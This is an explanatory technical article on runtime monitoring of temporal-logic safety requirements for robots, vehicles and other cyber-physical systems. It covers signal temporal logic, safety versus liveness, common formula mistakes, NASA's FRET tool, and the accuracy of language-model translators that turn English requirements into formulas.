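# Runtime monitoring of temporal-logic safety requirements for cyber-physical and learning-enabled systems

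## What a runtime monitor is and when one is needed

A runtime monitor is a program or device that reads measurements from a running system and checks whether the system meets a stated requirement. Simple monitors that compare one measurement with fixed limits have long been used, such as a car's low-fuel light or a hospital alarm that sounds when a patient's heart rate leaves a set range. Research on runtime verification deals with requirements that unfold over time, such as "whenever the robot comes close to a person, it slows down within a set time and stays slow until the person has moved away". Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about order and timing, and software then generates the monitor from the formula.

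Many systems that need monitors are cyber-physical, meaning that software controls physical equipment such as a robot, car, aircraft or insulin pump. A cyber-physical system is learning-enabled when a trained model does some of the perceiving, predicting or deciding.

### The parts of a monitored system

A mobile robot shares a corridor with people and must stay at least 0.5 m away from them. The robot's body, wheels and motors are the plant, which is the control engineering term for the physical equipment being controlled. Sensors such as a laser scanner measure the plant and its surroundings, and the controller turns those measurements into motor commands many times a second. In a learning-enabled robot, a neural network may sit between the sensors and the controller and identify which of the scanned shapes are people.

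A signal is any measured quantity that changes over time. The most important one here is the distance to the nearest person. The trace is the record of all signals over one run, or over the run so far. The requirement is a formula about those signals, and the monitor takes the formula and the trace and produces a verdict. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, likewise define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. Besides true and false, they allow verdicts such as "inconclusive" and a probability that the requirement holds.

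A person or a mechanism must receive the monitor's verdict. In Leucker and Schallhart's strict sense, runtime verification only detects violations and does not change the system's execution. Maler, in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, describes the wider use as a rule: if some pattern occurs, do the right thing. A human operator may act after hearing an alarm. If an automatic mechanism acts, the monitor becomes part of another feedback loop, above the one that sets wheel speeds. The receiver can also be an engineer who studies recorded runs later, which is called offline monitoring, as opposed to online monitoring of a live system. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, trace most of the methods they survey to offline checking of simulated runs during design.

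The monitor checks only the trace. If the scanner reports 0.8 m when the true distance is 0.4 m, the monitor checks 0.8 m against the requirement and raises no alarm.

### Why a proof in advance is often out of reach

The strongest assurance would be a proof, before the robot moves, that it cannot break the requirement. Model checking automates such proofs. An engineer supplies the requirement and a mathematical model of the system, typically a graph of states and transitions. The model checker turns the negation of the requirement into an automaton, an abstract machine that accepts exactly the runs that break the requirement. It then combines the automaton with the model and searches for a run that both allow. If there is none, every behaviour of the model meets the requirement.

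L(M) is the set of runs that the model M can produce, and L(φ) is the set of runs that satisfy the requirement φ. Model checking determines whether L(M) ⊆ L(φ), while monitoring checks whether one observed run w is in L(φ). Leucker and Schallhart note that, for nondeterministic finite automata, the inclusion problem is PSPACE-complete, while the membership problem is in a much easier complexity class. The known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems can take exponential time. In practice, model checking is difficult because of state explosion. For example, a system with 40 on/off variables has 2⁴⁰ possible states, about a trillion.

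Size is only one obstacle. Maler lists three premises behind this kind of verification: a very faithful model, formal requirements that correctly separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and a system small enough for the computation. He thinks the first two hold for only a narrow range of cyber-physical systems, essentially some hardware and software components taken by themselves. Software is unusual in having exact models all the way down to the transistors. A model of a motor, or of a person walking down a corridor, is a useful approximation, and a proof about the model is only as reliable as that approximation. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, point out a mathematical obstacle as well. For systems with continuous states, the model-checking problem is in most cases undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every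 instance.

Neural networks are even harder to verify. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on code that implements neural networks. The tools did well on single layers and activation functions, but they solved only a single-digit percentage of the problems on whole networks, and networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the upper limit of what they could handle. A network that detects people in camera images is orders of magnitude larger. Verifiers built for neural networks scale better, and the field's annual competition measures their scalability and speed. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scalability as a current challenge, along with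 the limited range of properties that can be specified for a network.

That last problem would remain on an infinitely fast computer. A verifier can prove that a network's output stays within bounds over a given set of inputs, but not that the network recognises every person, because nobody has a formula for which images contain one. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that monitoring has the same problem. Even "the robot is near the obstacle" needs an extra classifier or detector before a program can evaluate it, and that detector makes errors of its own. Monitoring therefore avoids the scaling problem but still requires a way to define what the pixels represent.

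*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), which presents the monitoring library of the same name, describes the practical response as letting the unverified component run, monitoring it, and keeping a safe fallback ready.

### Testing, and what monitoring gives up

Testing needs no proof or model, and every robot maker does it, but it can miss situations that the robot will meet in use. A test team can send adults, children and wheelchairs down the corridor, in daylight and in the dark, and still not test for a person stepping out from behind a laundry trolley. Bartocci and colleagues describe common practice for cyber-physical systems as running simulations and hoping that a finite set of runs covers an infinite space of behaviours well.

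Monitoring is closely related to testing. Some testers write only the inputs and use a program called an *oracle* to decide whether the outputs are acceptable. A monitor does the same job. Leucker and Schallhart see two differences of emphasis. Testers usually write an oracle by hand, whereas software generates a monitor from a formal requirement. Testers also work hard at choosing inputs, which is not part of monitoring. Leucker and Schallhart remark that building a monitor into the finished product amounts to "testing forever", which is in a certain sense complete because the monitor checks every run that takes place.

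A monitor's verdict applies only to the run it observed. A robot that would drive into the first child it met can run for a thousand hours without an alarm if no child comes by. Model checkers can draw conclusions about infinite behaviour from a finite part of it, because a finite-state model that returns to an earlier state can repeat the same loop forever. Monitors can't do this because they receive only a few variables of interest, not the system's full state. For example, a robot may be 0.8 m from a person on two occasions but have a weaker battery or worn brakes on the second.

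The verdict can also come too late. A monitor for the bare 0.5 m rule reports a violation only when the robot is already too close. Maler suggests watching for earlier warning signs. If a value must stay below a limit, the monitor should raise a flag when the value gets alarmingly close to it. If a customer must be served by a deadline, the monitor should identify customers who have waited long but can still be served in time. An online monitor also uses memory and processor time on the system it observes.

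In exchange, monitoring works on a black box. Of the three premises, it needs only the requirement, not the faithful model or the small system. Even the requirement need not describe all good behaviour. For example, a single rule about distance is worth monitoring even though it doesn't cover most of what a robot should do.

These trade-offs determine when a monitor is needed. Leucker and Schallhart recommend one where the real system may differ from the model used in the proof, where part of the software comes without source code, and where behaviour depends on surroundings that nobody can describe precisely. They would also monitor properties already proved, as a second check on safety-critical equipment. When the surroundings are uncertain, a monitor can check the assumptions behind a proof. For example, a proof that the robot always stops in time might assume that people walk no faster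 than a certain speed and that the floor is dry. The monitor can measure walking speed during operation and report when someone exceeds the assumed limit, since the proof then no longer applies. *Model Check What You Can, Runtime Verify the Rest* (2014) argues for merging the two methods into a single technology, so that developers can choose how much to verify beforehand and how much to monitor during operation.

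### Safety and liveness

Not every requirement suits a monitor. The most important distinction, which Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977, is between safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. For example, "the robot is never closer than 0.5 m to a person" is a safety property, and "the robot eventually reaches its charging station" is a liveness property.

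*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the formal definition of liveness, along with one of safety. Let P be a property, σ an infinite run, and σᵢ the first i states of σ.

- P is a safety property if, for every σ that violates P, there is some i such that σᵢ followed by any continuation whatever also violates P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite run α has at least one continuation β such that α followed by β satisfies P.

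A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be repaired afterwards, so a monitor can report it at that moment. While the run continues, the monitor can never confirm that the robot will always keep its distance, because the next measurement may be 0.4 m, which is too close. The verdict stays "inconclusive" unless a violation occurs. For a liveness property, such as the robot eventually reaching its charger, the monitor can report success once the robot arrives, but no finite trace proves a violation, because the robot might still arrive later.

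Most useful requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the robot waits until the doorway is clear" divides into the safety property "the robot does not move before the doorway is clear" and the liveness property "the doorway is eventually clear". A monitor can catch a violation of the safety property but not of the liveness property.

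For some requirements, a monitor can never declare success or failure. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives the classic example, "every request is eventually followed by a grant". The monitor can't declare success because a later request may go unanswered, and it can't declare failure because a missing grant may still come. If the requirement has a time limit, such as "every request is followed by a grant within 5 time units", the monitor can declare failure once 5 units have passed after a request without a grant, since the requirement is then broken whatever comes next.

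Amara and colleagues turn this into a rule that an engineer can apply to the text of a formula in metric temporal logic, which is temporal logic with time limits. A monitor can detect every violation of a formula if each "until" without a time limit is under an odd number of negations, and every satisfaction if each is under an even number. "Eventually p" abbreviates "true until p", where the "until" is under no negations, so a monitor can detect every satisfaction. "Always p" abbreviates "not (true until not p)", where the "until" is under one negation, so a monitor can detect every violation. The request-and-grant formula, written out, is "not (true until (request and not (true until grant)))". Its outer "until" is under one negation and its inner one is under two, so the formula meets neither condition. If the inner "until" is given a limit of 5 time units, the rule no longer applies to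 it, and a monitor can detect every violation of the formula.

For physical systems, putting a time limit on a liveness requirement rarely gives up anything useful. Maler doubts that unbounded liveness is useful for monitoring at all, and requiring a robot to reach its charger eventually is of little practical use if any delay is allowed. But someone has to choose the limit, and a robot that arrives one second late then violates the requirement.

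### A short history

In the 1970s, most work on program correctness compared a program's final output with its input. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, turned to programs such as operating systems, which normally do not halt and whose correctness depends on how they behave over time. He concentrated on two notions: invariance, where a condition holds throughout a run, and eventuality, where one situation sooner or later leads to another. To reason about them, he adapted tense logic, which philosophers had developed for statements about the past and future. He left the question of whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds as a separate subject. He received the Turing Award for temporal logic in 1996 (Maler, 2010, *Amir Pnueli and the Dawn of Hybrid Systems*).

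For physical equipment, the question that Pnueli set aside is often the main one. In 1990, Ron Koymans's metric temporal logic added time limits to the operators. In 2004, Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković added conditions on real-valued signals, such as "distance is at least 0.5 m", to create signal temporal logic (STL). Maler writes that they originally developed it for analog and mixed-signal circuits, hoping to spare engineers the tedium of sorting simulation traces by eye. STL has since spread to robotics, control engineering and biomedicine, and Bartocci and colleagues attribute some of its popularity to how simply it combines continuous time with numerical conditions.

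All these logics still gave yes-or-no answers, which don't show how close a signal is to breaking a rule. Fainekos and Pappas illustrated this with two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One satisfies it comfortably, while the other barely does and fails with a little noise. They proposed measuring how large a disturbance a signal can tolerate before the answer changes, a quantity now called robustness. In 2010 Alexandre Donzé and Maler developed such measures for real-valued signals, in time as well as in value.

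### From requirement to response

The first step in building a monitor is to write the requirement as a formula, either directly or by translating a user's plain-language description and checking that the result means what the user intended. Engineers then compute how far recorded runs are from violating the formula, move that computation onto the running system, account for errors in learned perception, and look for warnings that come early enough to be useful. They must also prepare a response to the monitor's alarms and test the monitor before anyone relies on it.

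## Writing a safety requirement as a formula

A person would understand the instruction "Keep away from people, and slow down when you get close to one", but a program can't check it because it doesn't specify how far away the robot must stay, what speed counts as slow, or how long the robot may take to slow down. An engineer has to specify all three to write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL).

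### The grammar of STL

The smallest STL formula is a predicate, a numerical condition on the signals at one moment, such as "distance > 0.5". Yamaguchi and colleagues build every other formula from predicates with this grammar, in which f is a function of one or more signals, c is a constant, and I is a time window such as [0,2] or [0,∞):

φ ::= f > c | ¬φ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | φ₁ U_I φ₂ | φ₁ S_I φ₂

The vertical bars separate the permitted forms. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", U means "until" and S means "since". Each formula is either true or false at each time t of a trace:

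- f > c is true at t if the value of f at t is greater than c.
- ¬φ is true at t if φ is false at t.
- φ₁ ∨ φ₂ is true at t if at least one of the two is true at t.
- φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ is true at t if φ₂ is true at some time t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ₁ is true at every time from t up to, but not including, t′.
- φ₁ S[a,b] φ₂ is the mirror image in the past: φ₂ is true at some time t′ between t − b and t − a, and φ₁ is true at every time after t′, up to and including t.

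A whole trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first moment of the trace. Engineers seldom write in the bare grammar. They mostly use abbreviations:

| Written | Meaning | Short for |
|---|---|---|
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ) |
| φ → ψ | if φ, then ψ | ¬φ ∨ ψ |
| F_I φ | eventually: φ at some time in the coming window | true U_I φ |
| G_I φ | always: φ at every time in the coming window | ¬F_I ¬φ |
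| O_I φ | once: φ at some time in the past window | true S_I φ |
| H_I φ | historically: φ at every time in the past window | ¬O_I ¬φ |
| ↑φ | φ has just become true | φ now, and ¬φ at the previous sample |

An operator without a window extends to the end of the trace, or back to its start if it is a past operator. The grammar already covers conditions with ≥ and ≤, since "x ≤ 1" can be written as ¬(x > 1).

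### From a sentence to a formula

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned German motorway law into formulas in four steps. They extracted the rules from statutes and court decisions, restated each one precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, defined the functions and predicates it needed, and then wrote the formula. The formulas are in metric temporal logic, so each predicate is already evaluated to true or false before it enters them. Much of the difficulty is in defining the predicates. A car is "in congestion", for example, if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are driving at 2.78 m/s (10 km/h) or less. A car is "at a standstill" if its speed is within 0.01 m/s of zero. In a later paper on intersections, members of the same group set that tolerance at 0.1 m/s.

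The first step is to choose signals that the corridor robot can measure. The distance d to the nearest person, in metres, and the robot's speed v, in metres per second, are enough here. No sensor on the robot measures whether a person feels crowded, though that may be closer to what the designers care about.

Next come the thresholds. The robot must never be closer than 0.5 m, "close" means 1.0 m or less, and "slow" means 0.2 m/s or less. The formula will contain only the bare numbers, so its author has to record the units separately. A threshold can also depend on other signals. The motorway rules define the safe distance to the vehicle ahead as

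v²/(2a) − v_p²/(2a_p) + v·t_r

where v and a are the car's own speed and strongest braking, v_p and a_p are those of the vehicle ahead, and t_r is the reaction time. With the published values of 10.0 m/s², 10.5 m/s² and 0.3 s, two cars that both drive at 30 m/s need a gap of 45.0 − 42.9 + 9.0 ≈ 11 m. With a reaction time of one second, the same formula gives 32 m. The choice of one parameter can therefore decide whether a driver has broken the rule.

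The third step is to set the time windows. The robot may take two seconds to slow down. That is generous, because at 0.6 m/s it could cover the half metre between "close" and "too close" in less than one second. A robot can therefore slow down in time and still come too close, so the monitor needs both rules. Combining the pieces gives two formulas:

- **Formula A:** G(d ≥ 0.5). The robot is never closer than 0.5 m to a person.
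- **Formula B:** G(d ≤ 1.0 → F[0,2](v ≤ 0.2)). Whenever the robot is within 1.0 m of a person, its speed is at most 0.2 m/s at some moment in the next two seconds.

The following run has seven samples, one second apart. The last three columns evaluate the parts of Formula B.

| t (s) | d (m) | v (m/s) | d ≤ 1.0 | F[0,2](v ≤ 0.2) | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | false | false | true |
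| 1 | 1.3 | 0.6 | false | false | true |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | true | true | true |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | true | true | true |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.15 | true | true | true |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.15 | true | true | true |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | false | false | true |

The smallest distance is 0.7 m, so the run satisfies A. It also satisfies B, because the implication is true in every row. The tightest case is t = 2, when the robot has just come close and its speed is still 0.5 m/s. The window contains the samples at 2, 3 and 4 seconds, and only the last is slow enough. With a window of [0,1], the same run would violate B.

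Two conventions affect such verdicts. First, Yamaguchi and colleagues ignore any part of a window that lies beyond the end of the trace. If the recording had stopped at t = 3, the window that opens at t = 2 would contain only the speeds 0.5 and 0.3, and the run would violate B even though the robot had another second to slow down. Second, under the discrete-time reading used here, the formula applies only at the samples, so a person who steps to within 0.4 m and back between two samples does not affect the verdict. One sample per second is far too slow for a real robot.

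### Four common patterns

Most published requirements take one of a few forms, and authors often reuse a form deliberately. For example, *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses one STL template for the standard's dangerous highway situations and fills in the parts for each situation.

An **invariant** has the form G(p), which means that p holds at every moment. Formula A is an invariant, and so is the motorway speed rule of Maierhofer and colleagues, which has four parts. A car must stay below the lane's speed limit, the limit for its type of vehicle, the speed at which it could still stop within its field of view, and the speed from which it could slow to a lower limit ahead without braking abruptly. About 78% of more than 2,500 recorded vehicles obeyed the rule.

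A **bounded response** has the form G(p → F[0,b] q), which means that whenever p holds, q must hold within b time units. Formula B is an example. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) discusses requirements for four systems, including a mechanical lung ventilator. When the ventilator is in start-up mode and has finished initialising, its controller must be in self-test mode at the next time step. If the window counts steps, that is roughly G((startup ∧ ↑init_done) → F[1,1] self_test). The window can also have zero length. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) formalises requirements for a robot that helps people to dress, one of which is that the robot stops moving immediately when it loses track of the user.

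**Stabilisation** means that a signal reaches an acceptable range in time and then stays there: G(p → F[0,a] G[0,b] q). The motorway rule on safe distance is of this kind. If another car cuts in, the driver behind isn't at fault for the short gap but must restore the safe distance within 3 seconds. Maierhofer and colleagues express this by suspending the rule for 3 seconds after the cut-in begins:

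G((same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3] ↑cut_in) → safe_distance)

After the 3 seconds, the gap must be safe at every moment, so the "stay there" part of the formula has no end time. About 63% of the recorded vehicles complied. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula to plan a car's path, but with the window [0,10]. That window is counted in steps of 0.2 seconds, so a driver has 2 seconds to recover, not 10. An engineer who copies a formula from one tool to another has to check the unit of time as well as the units of the signals.

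STL can express stabilisation only around a level that the formula's author knows in advance. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the level is unknown: after a switch turns on, a signal must settle within 10 time units and then stay within ±0.5 of some constant value for at least 8 time units. The paper's richer logic can introduce a variable for that value. It can also require a signal to return to the value it had before a disturbance. In STL, the author would have to compute the earlier value outside the formula and supply it as an extra signal.

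**Precedence** has the form G(q → O p): q may happen only if p has happened before. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, use it for stop signs:

G((passing_line ∧ stop_sign ∧ ¬traffic_light) → O G[0,3](line_in_front ∧ standstill))

A car must stand still in front of the stop line for 3 seconds before passing it. The car counts as in front of the line only when it is less than 1.0 m away, so a cautious driver who stops 1.5 m short and then drives on breaks the formal rule. The dressing robot also has a precedence requirement, which allows it to confirm that it has found the right garment only after an internal check has succeeded.

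### Mistakes that let bad runs pass

All the mistakes below produce valid formulas, so no syntax checker will find them.

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so a run in which the condition is never true satisfies the formula *vacuously*, whatever else happens. Suppose the scanner reports distances in centimetres instead of metres. The seven readings become 160, 130, 90, 80, 70, 90 and 120, the condition d ≤ 1.0 is never true, and the robot can pass people at high speed without violating B. Formula A also becomes useless, because the robot would have to be within half a centimetre of someone to violate it.

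Vacuity also inflates published results. The motorway recordings never included a situation that called for an emergency lane in congestion, so all vehicles counted as obeying that rule. At the two intersections with stop signs, about 90% of vehicles obeyed the stop rule, but most vehicles never passed the sign. All the violations must have come from the minority that did, so fewer than about 80% of the drivers who passed the sign can have complied. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff report that many drivers rolled slowly across the line or stopped on it. A simple precaution is to count how often the rule's condition comes true and report the count with the verdict. RTAMT, the monitoring library of Yamaguchi and colleagues, can also compute how far a run was from triggering the rule.

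Another mistake is to leave out a time limit. Under G(d ≤ 1.0 → F(v ≤ 0.2)), the robot could circle a person at 0.6 m/s for ten minutes and still satisfy the rule by stopping afterwards. A live monitor could never report a violation, as with the request-and-grant rule that has no deadline. Past operators can also need a limit. The O in the stop-sign formula has no window, so in a recording with two stop signs, a single stop at the first would also count for the second. The formula works in its original paper because the paper assumes that each recording contains only one intersection.

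The third mistake is to trigger a rule on a level when the engineer means a change. Suppose the robot must chime within two seconds when someone comes close, and an engineer writes G(d ≤ 1.0 → F[0,2] chime). In the example run, the robot chimes only at t = 3. The condition is still true at t = 4, so the formula requires another chime between 4 and 6 seconds, and the run violates it. Using ↑(d ≤ 1.0) as the condition fixes this, because the distance falls below the threshold only once, at t = 2. The stop-sign rule also defines "passing the line" as a change, in which the line is in front of the car now but not at the next step. A level is sometimes the better trigger, though. If Formula B used ↑(d ≤ 1.0), the robot could slow down once and then speed up again with the person still beside it.

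Even with the level trigger, Formula B does not require the robot to *stay* slow. In the example run, the single slow sample at t = 4 is enough for the three windows that open at 2, 3 and 4 seconds. During a longer encounter, the robot would need only one slow sample in every three. A run with the same distances but speeds of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.15, 0.6 and 0.15 m/s satisfies B, although at t = 5 the robot is moving at full speed 0.9 m from a person.

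An obvious repair is to require a period of slow driving, as in F[0,2] G[0,3](v ≤ 0.2). The original run violates that version, because the robot speeds up at t = 6, when the person is already 1.2 m away and it has every right to. Suspending the rule for a grace period, as in the motorway formula, works better:

- **Formula C:** G(H[0,2](d ≤ 1.0) → v ≤ 0.2). If the person has been within 1.0 m for the last two seconds, the robot is slow now.

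The condition is true at 4 and 5 seconds in both runs. The original run satisfies C because its speed is 0.15 m/s at both times. The second run violates C at 5 seconds.

Formula C also has a gap. If the measured distance fluctuates around 1.0 m, each reading of 1.01 m restarts the two-second period. Engineers usually handle this with two thresholds, one for starting and another for stopping. Farrell and colleagues also discuss one such requirement, for an aircraft engine controller. When the difference between a set value and the observed value rises above one limit, the controller enters a mode that prevents engine surge and stall, and it must stay in that mode until the difference falls below another limit.

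### Structured English

Many of the people who know what the system should do find formulas like these hard to read. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret STL, though they add that in engineering practice experts usually write the formulas or software derives them from data. NASA's free Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in FRETish, a restricted form of English with a fixed order of fields, and generates the temporal logic from them.

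Formula B in FRETish would be "whenever d <= 1.0 Robot shall within 2 seconds satisfy v <= 0.2". Its fields are:

| Field | In this requirement | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | left out | the modes of operation in which the rule applies; here, the whole run |
| Condition | whenever d <= 1.0 | when the rule applies |
| Component | Robot | which part of the system is responsible |
| Timing | within 2 seconds | when the response is due |
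| Response | satisfy v <= 0.2 | what must be true |

FRET classifies the sentence by its types of scope, condition and timing, which here are "none", "continual" and "within". Each combination of types has its own formula template. In the notation used above, the template for this combination is G(condition → F[0,n] response), and filling in the condition, n and the response gives Formula B.

The word that introduces a condition determines whether the rule depends on a level or a change. "Whenever" makes the condition continual, so the rule applies at every moment when the person is close. "When", "if" or "upon" makes it a trigger, so the rule applies only when the condition becomes true, or at the start if it is already true. If someone switches the robot on while standing next to it, the plain ↑ operator would miss the trigger because it needs an earlier sample.

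FRET also makes it easy to forget a time limit. If the author leaves out the timing field, FRET reads the requirement as "eventually". One published requirement for the engine controller is that it shall satisfy its control objectives if there are sensor faults while it is tracking the pilot's commands. The sentence has no timing, so the generated formula allows the controller to satisfy those objectives at any later time.

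*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes a newer version of the language with a field for probabilities. Chakraborty and colleagues used it to require that the dressing robot detect potential collisions with a probability of at least 0.9. Such requirements suit tools that analyse a probabilistic model of the system. A single missed detection at runtime doesn't show that the robot violates the requirement, because a robot that meets it can also miss a potential collision.

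FRET's main contribution may be the questions that people must answer to fill in its fields. Farrell and colleagues report that an industrial partner's 14 requirements for the engine controller grew to 42 after the team discussed them and studied the test cases. Chakraborty and colleagues reduced 146 requirements to 117, because many that came from different hazards described the same behaviour. Their work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the dressing robot to clarify vague wording. "Timely" became 5 time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and both numbers came from the expert's experience in the laboratory. Neither FRET nor a program that translates free English can supply such numbers when the original sentence doesn't include them.

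## Translating a user's words into a formula

Software can draft a formula from ordinary English, so the person who states a requirement doesn't need to know temporal logic or the fixed sentence forms of FRET. People use this software during design to translate requirements from documents, when an expert has time to review the formula. They also use it during operation, when the input may be a command to a robot that can act on the formula seconds later without anyone having read it.

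### One instruction in four steps

A supervisor tells the corridor robot, "Whenever someone is within a metre of you, slow to 20 centimetres per second within two seconds." Translating this instruction into a formula takes four steps, although some programs do them all at once.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the conditions | Whenever p₁, p₂ within two seconds |
| Choose the operators | G(p₁ → F[two seconds] p₂) |
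| Ground the words in signals | G(d ≤ a metre → F[two seconds](v ≤ 20 centimetres per second)) |
| Fill in numbers and units | G(d ≤ 1.0 → F[0,2](v ≤ 0.2)) |

The first step, which researchers call lifting, replaces each phrase that describes a condition with a placeholder. The lifted sentence looks much the same for a robot as for a lung ventilator, so a translator trained on one system can work on another. In the second step, "whenever" becomes G with an implication, and the second "within" becomes F. The first "within" is about distance and needs no temporal operator. The third step must turn "slow to" into ≤ rather than =, because a robot that stops also complies. The last step converts centimetres to metres.

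The result is Formula B. A mistake in any step usually produces another valid formula with a different meaning. For example, if the program skips the conversion, the second condition becomes v ≤ 20, and a robot that drives at 0.6 m/s can never violate the rule.

### Letting a language model write the formula

*NeuroSTAR* (2026) divides automatic translation programs into three generations. Early programs used classifiers to match each sentence to one of a library of standard patterns. Later ones used medium-sized language models, such as Google's T5, fine-tuned on pairs of sentences and formulas. The most recent ones use large language models.

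The simplest design is to give a large model the instruction, a list of signals and a few worked examples, and ask for the formula. This needs no training data, accepts any wording and can in principle produce any formula. However, a model can learn what formulas look like without getting their content right. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested GPT-4o on requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), where each condition is a named proposition that is either true or false. Adding five examples to the prompt raised the share of syntactically correct formulas from 67.4% to 78.2%, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 8.3% to 14.7%. The paper's own specialised system reached 27.8%. GPT-4o mostly failed at grounding, either using proposition names that did not match the ones supplied or inventing new ones.

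Training on the task can matter more than the size of the model. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, gave GPT-5.2 twenty examples and found that 48% of its formulas were wrong. T5, a far smaller and older model, was wrong about 2% of the time after fine-tuning. The gap probably overstates the difference in understanding, since a fine-tuned model also learns the habits of the people who wrote the reference formulas. In the benchmark, 114 instructions have conflicting reference formulas, so even a perfect reader of English could not score 100%. Wang and colleagues respond by letting the translator abstain when its answer looks unreliable.

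### Restricting the output with a grammar

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. T5 selects each token from a vocabulary of about 32,000, of which only a few can continue a formula correctly. For instance, a proposition or another operator can follow "G(", but a closing bracket cannot.

English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, run a parser alongside the model. At each step t the parser supplies the set V_t of tokens that the grammar allows, which has between 1 and 20 members. The program sets the score of every other token to −∞. If z_v is the model's score for token v, the probability of an allowed token becomes

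p′(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), with the sum over all u in V_t,

and the probability of every other token is zero. The output therefore always follows the grammar. The method applies the same restriction during training, where the loss for the correct token y is −log p′(y). This is never larger than the ordinary loss, because the sum in the denominator has fewer terms, and training no longer spends effort on ruling out tokens that the grammar already excludes.

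The system also restricts the lifting step. A large model that rewrites a sentence with placeholders may change other words too, and in one example it dropped the word "eventually", which the translation needed. English and colleagues instead use BERT, a small model that labels the existing words and can't change them. In "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", BERT gives "asset" and "it" the same number, so both refer to the same thing in the formula.

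After training on 2,000 examples, the system translated 99.9%, 99.8% and 99.1% of test sentences correctly on three datasets. These datasets contain only 39, 188 and 142 distinct formulas, so nearly every test formula had probably appeared in the training data. English and colleagues also tested the system on each dataset after leaving it out of training, which is closer to the situation of an engineer with a new kind of robot. Accuracy fell to 63.2%, 41.1% and 21.2%, though the same kind of model did worse without the grammar.

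A formula can also be grammatical without being sensible. For example, G(d ≤ 0.5) requires the robot to stay within half a metre of someone at all times.

### Grounding as a choice from a list

To avoid invented names like those in the GPT-4o experiment, one can instead restrict the model to choosing from things that the system can measure or do. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) starts from a system signature, which lists types, such as item and location; constants, which are the particular items and locations; and templates that take arguments, such as deliver(item, location).

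Suppose the instruction is "find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping". The signature includes a backpack and a loading dock, but not the words "bookbag" or "shipping". GinSign first chooses a template for each phrase, here "search" and "deliver". The template sets the number and types of its arguments, so GinSign can narrow each later choice by discarding constants of the wrong type. The warehouse signature in the experiments has 5 templates and 82 constants of two types. If the types were equally common, a template with one argument of each type could be filled in 41 × 41 = 1,681 ways. GinSign would instead choose once among 5 templates and twice among 41 constants.

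An accuracy figure that ignores grounding is weak evidence that a monitor could use the formula. On three sets of instructions, for traffic lights, search and rescue, and a warehouse, both GinSign and an earlier system called Lang2LTL got the logical structure right every time. When the propositions also had to refer to the right things, GinSign scored 98.3%, 93.4% and 95.0%, and Lang2LTL scored 73.6%, 59.0% and 38.8%. The warehouse is hardest for most methods because people use many different words for the same item.

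Because GinSign's input includes the list of candidates, an engineer can supply a new signature without retraining the model. On a domain left out of training, its accuracy in selecting arguments was still 94–97%. Its F1 score for arguments, which combines precision and recall, fell to between 61% and 73%, so performance was weaker than accuracy alone suggests.

Because GinSign chooses from a list, it assigns an element of the signature to every phrase, even when nothing fits. If a user asks the corridor robot not to make people feel crowded, the nearest signal may be d, and the translator will use it without warning that the fit is poor. English and colleagues note that GinSign doesn't yet ground numbers or time limits, which almost every STL formula needs.

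### Units, thresholds and time limits

Language models are less reliable at arithmetic than simple programs, so *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model with 4 billion parameters to interpret the user's sentence and call small programs for the arithmetic. One program converts durations to seconds, another converts units, a third evaluates expressions such as 2 × 900, and a fourth computes the time between two clock readings.

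Take a requirement that an aircraft must, at some moment in the next 30 minutes, be above 10,000 feet and flying at 200 knots or more. The model asks for three conversions, and the programs return 1,800 seconds, 3,048 metres and 102.89 metres per second. The model then assembles the formula:

F[0,1800](altitude > 3048.0 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89)

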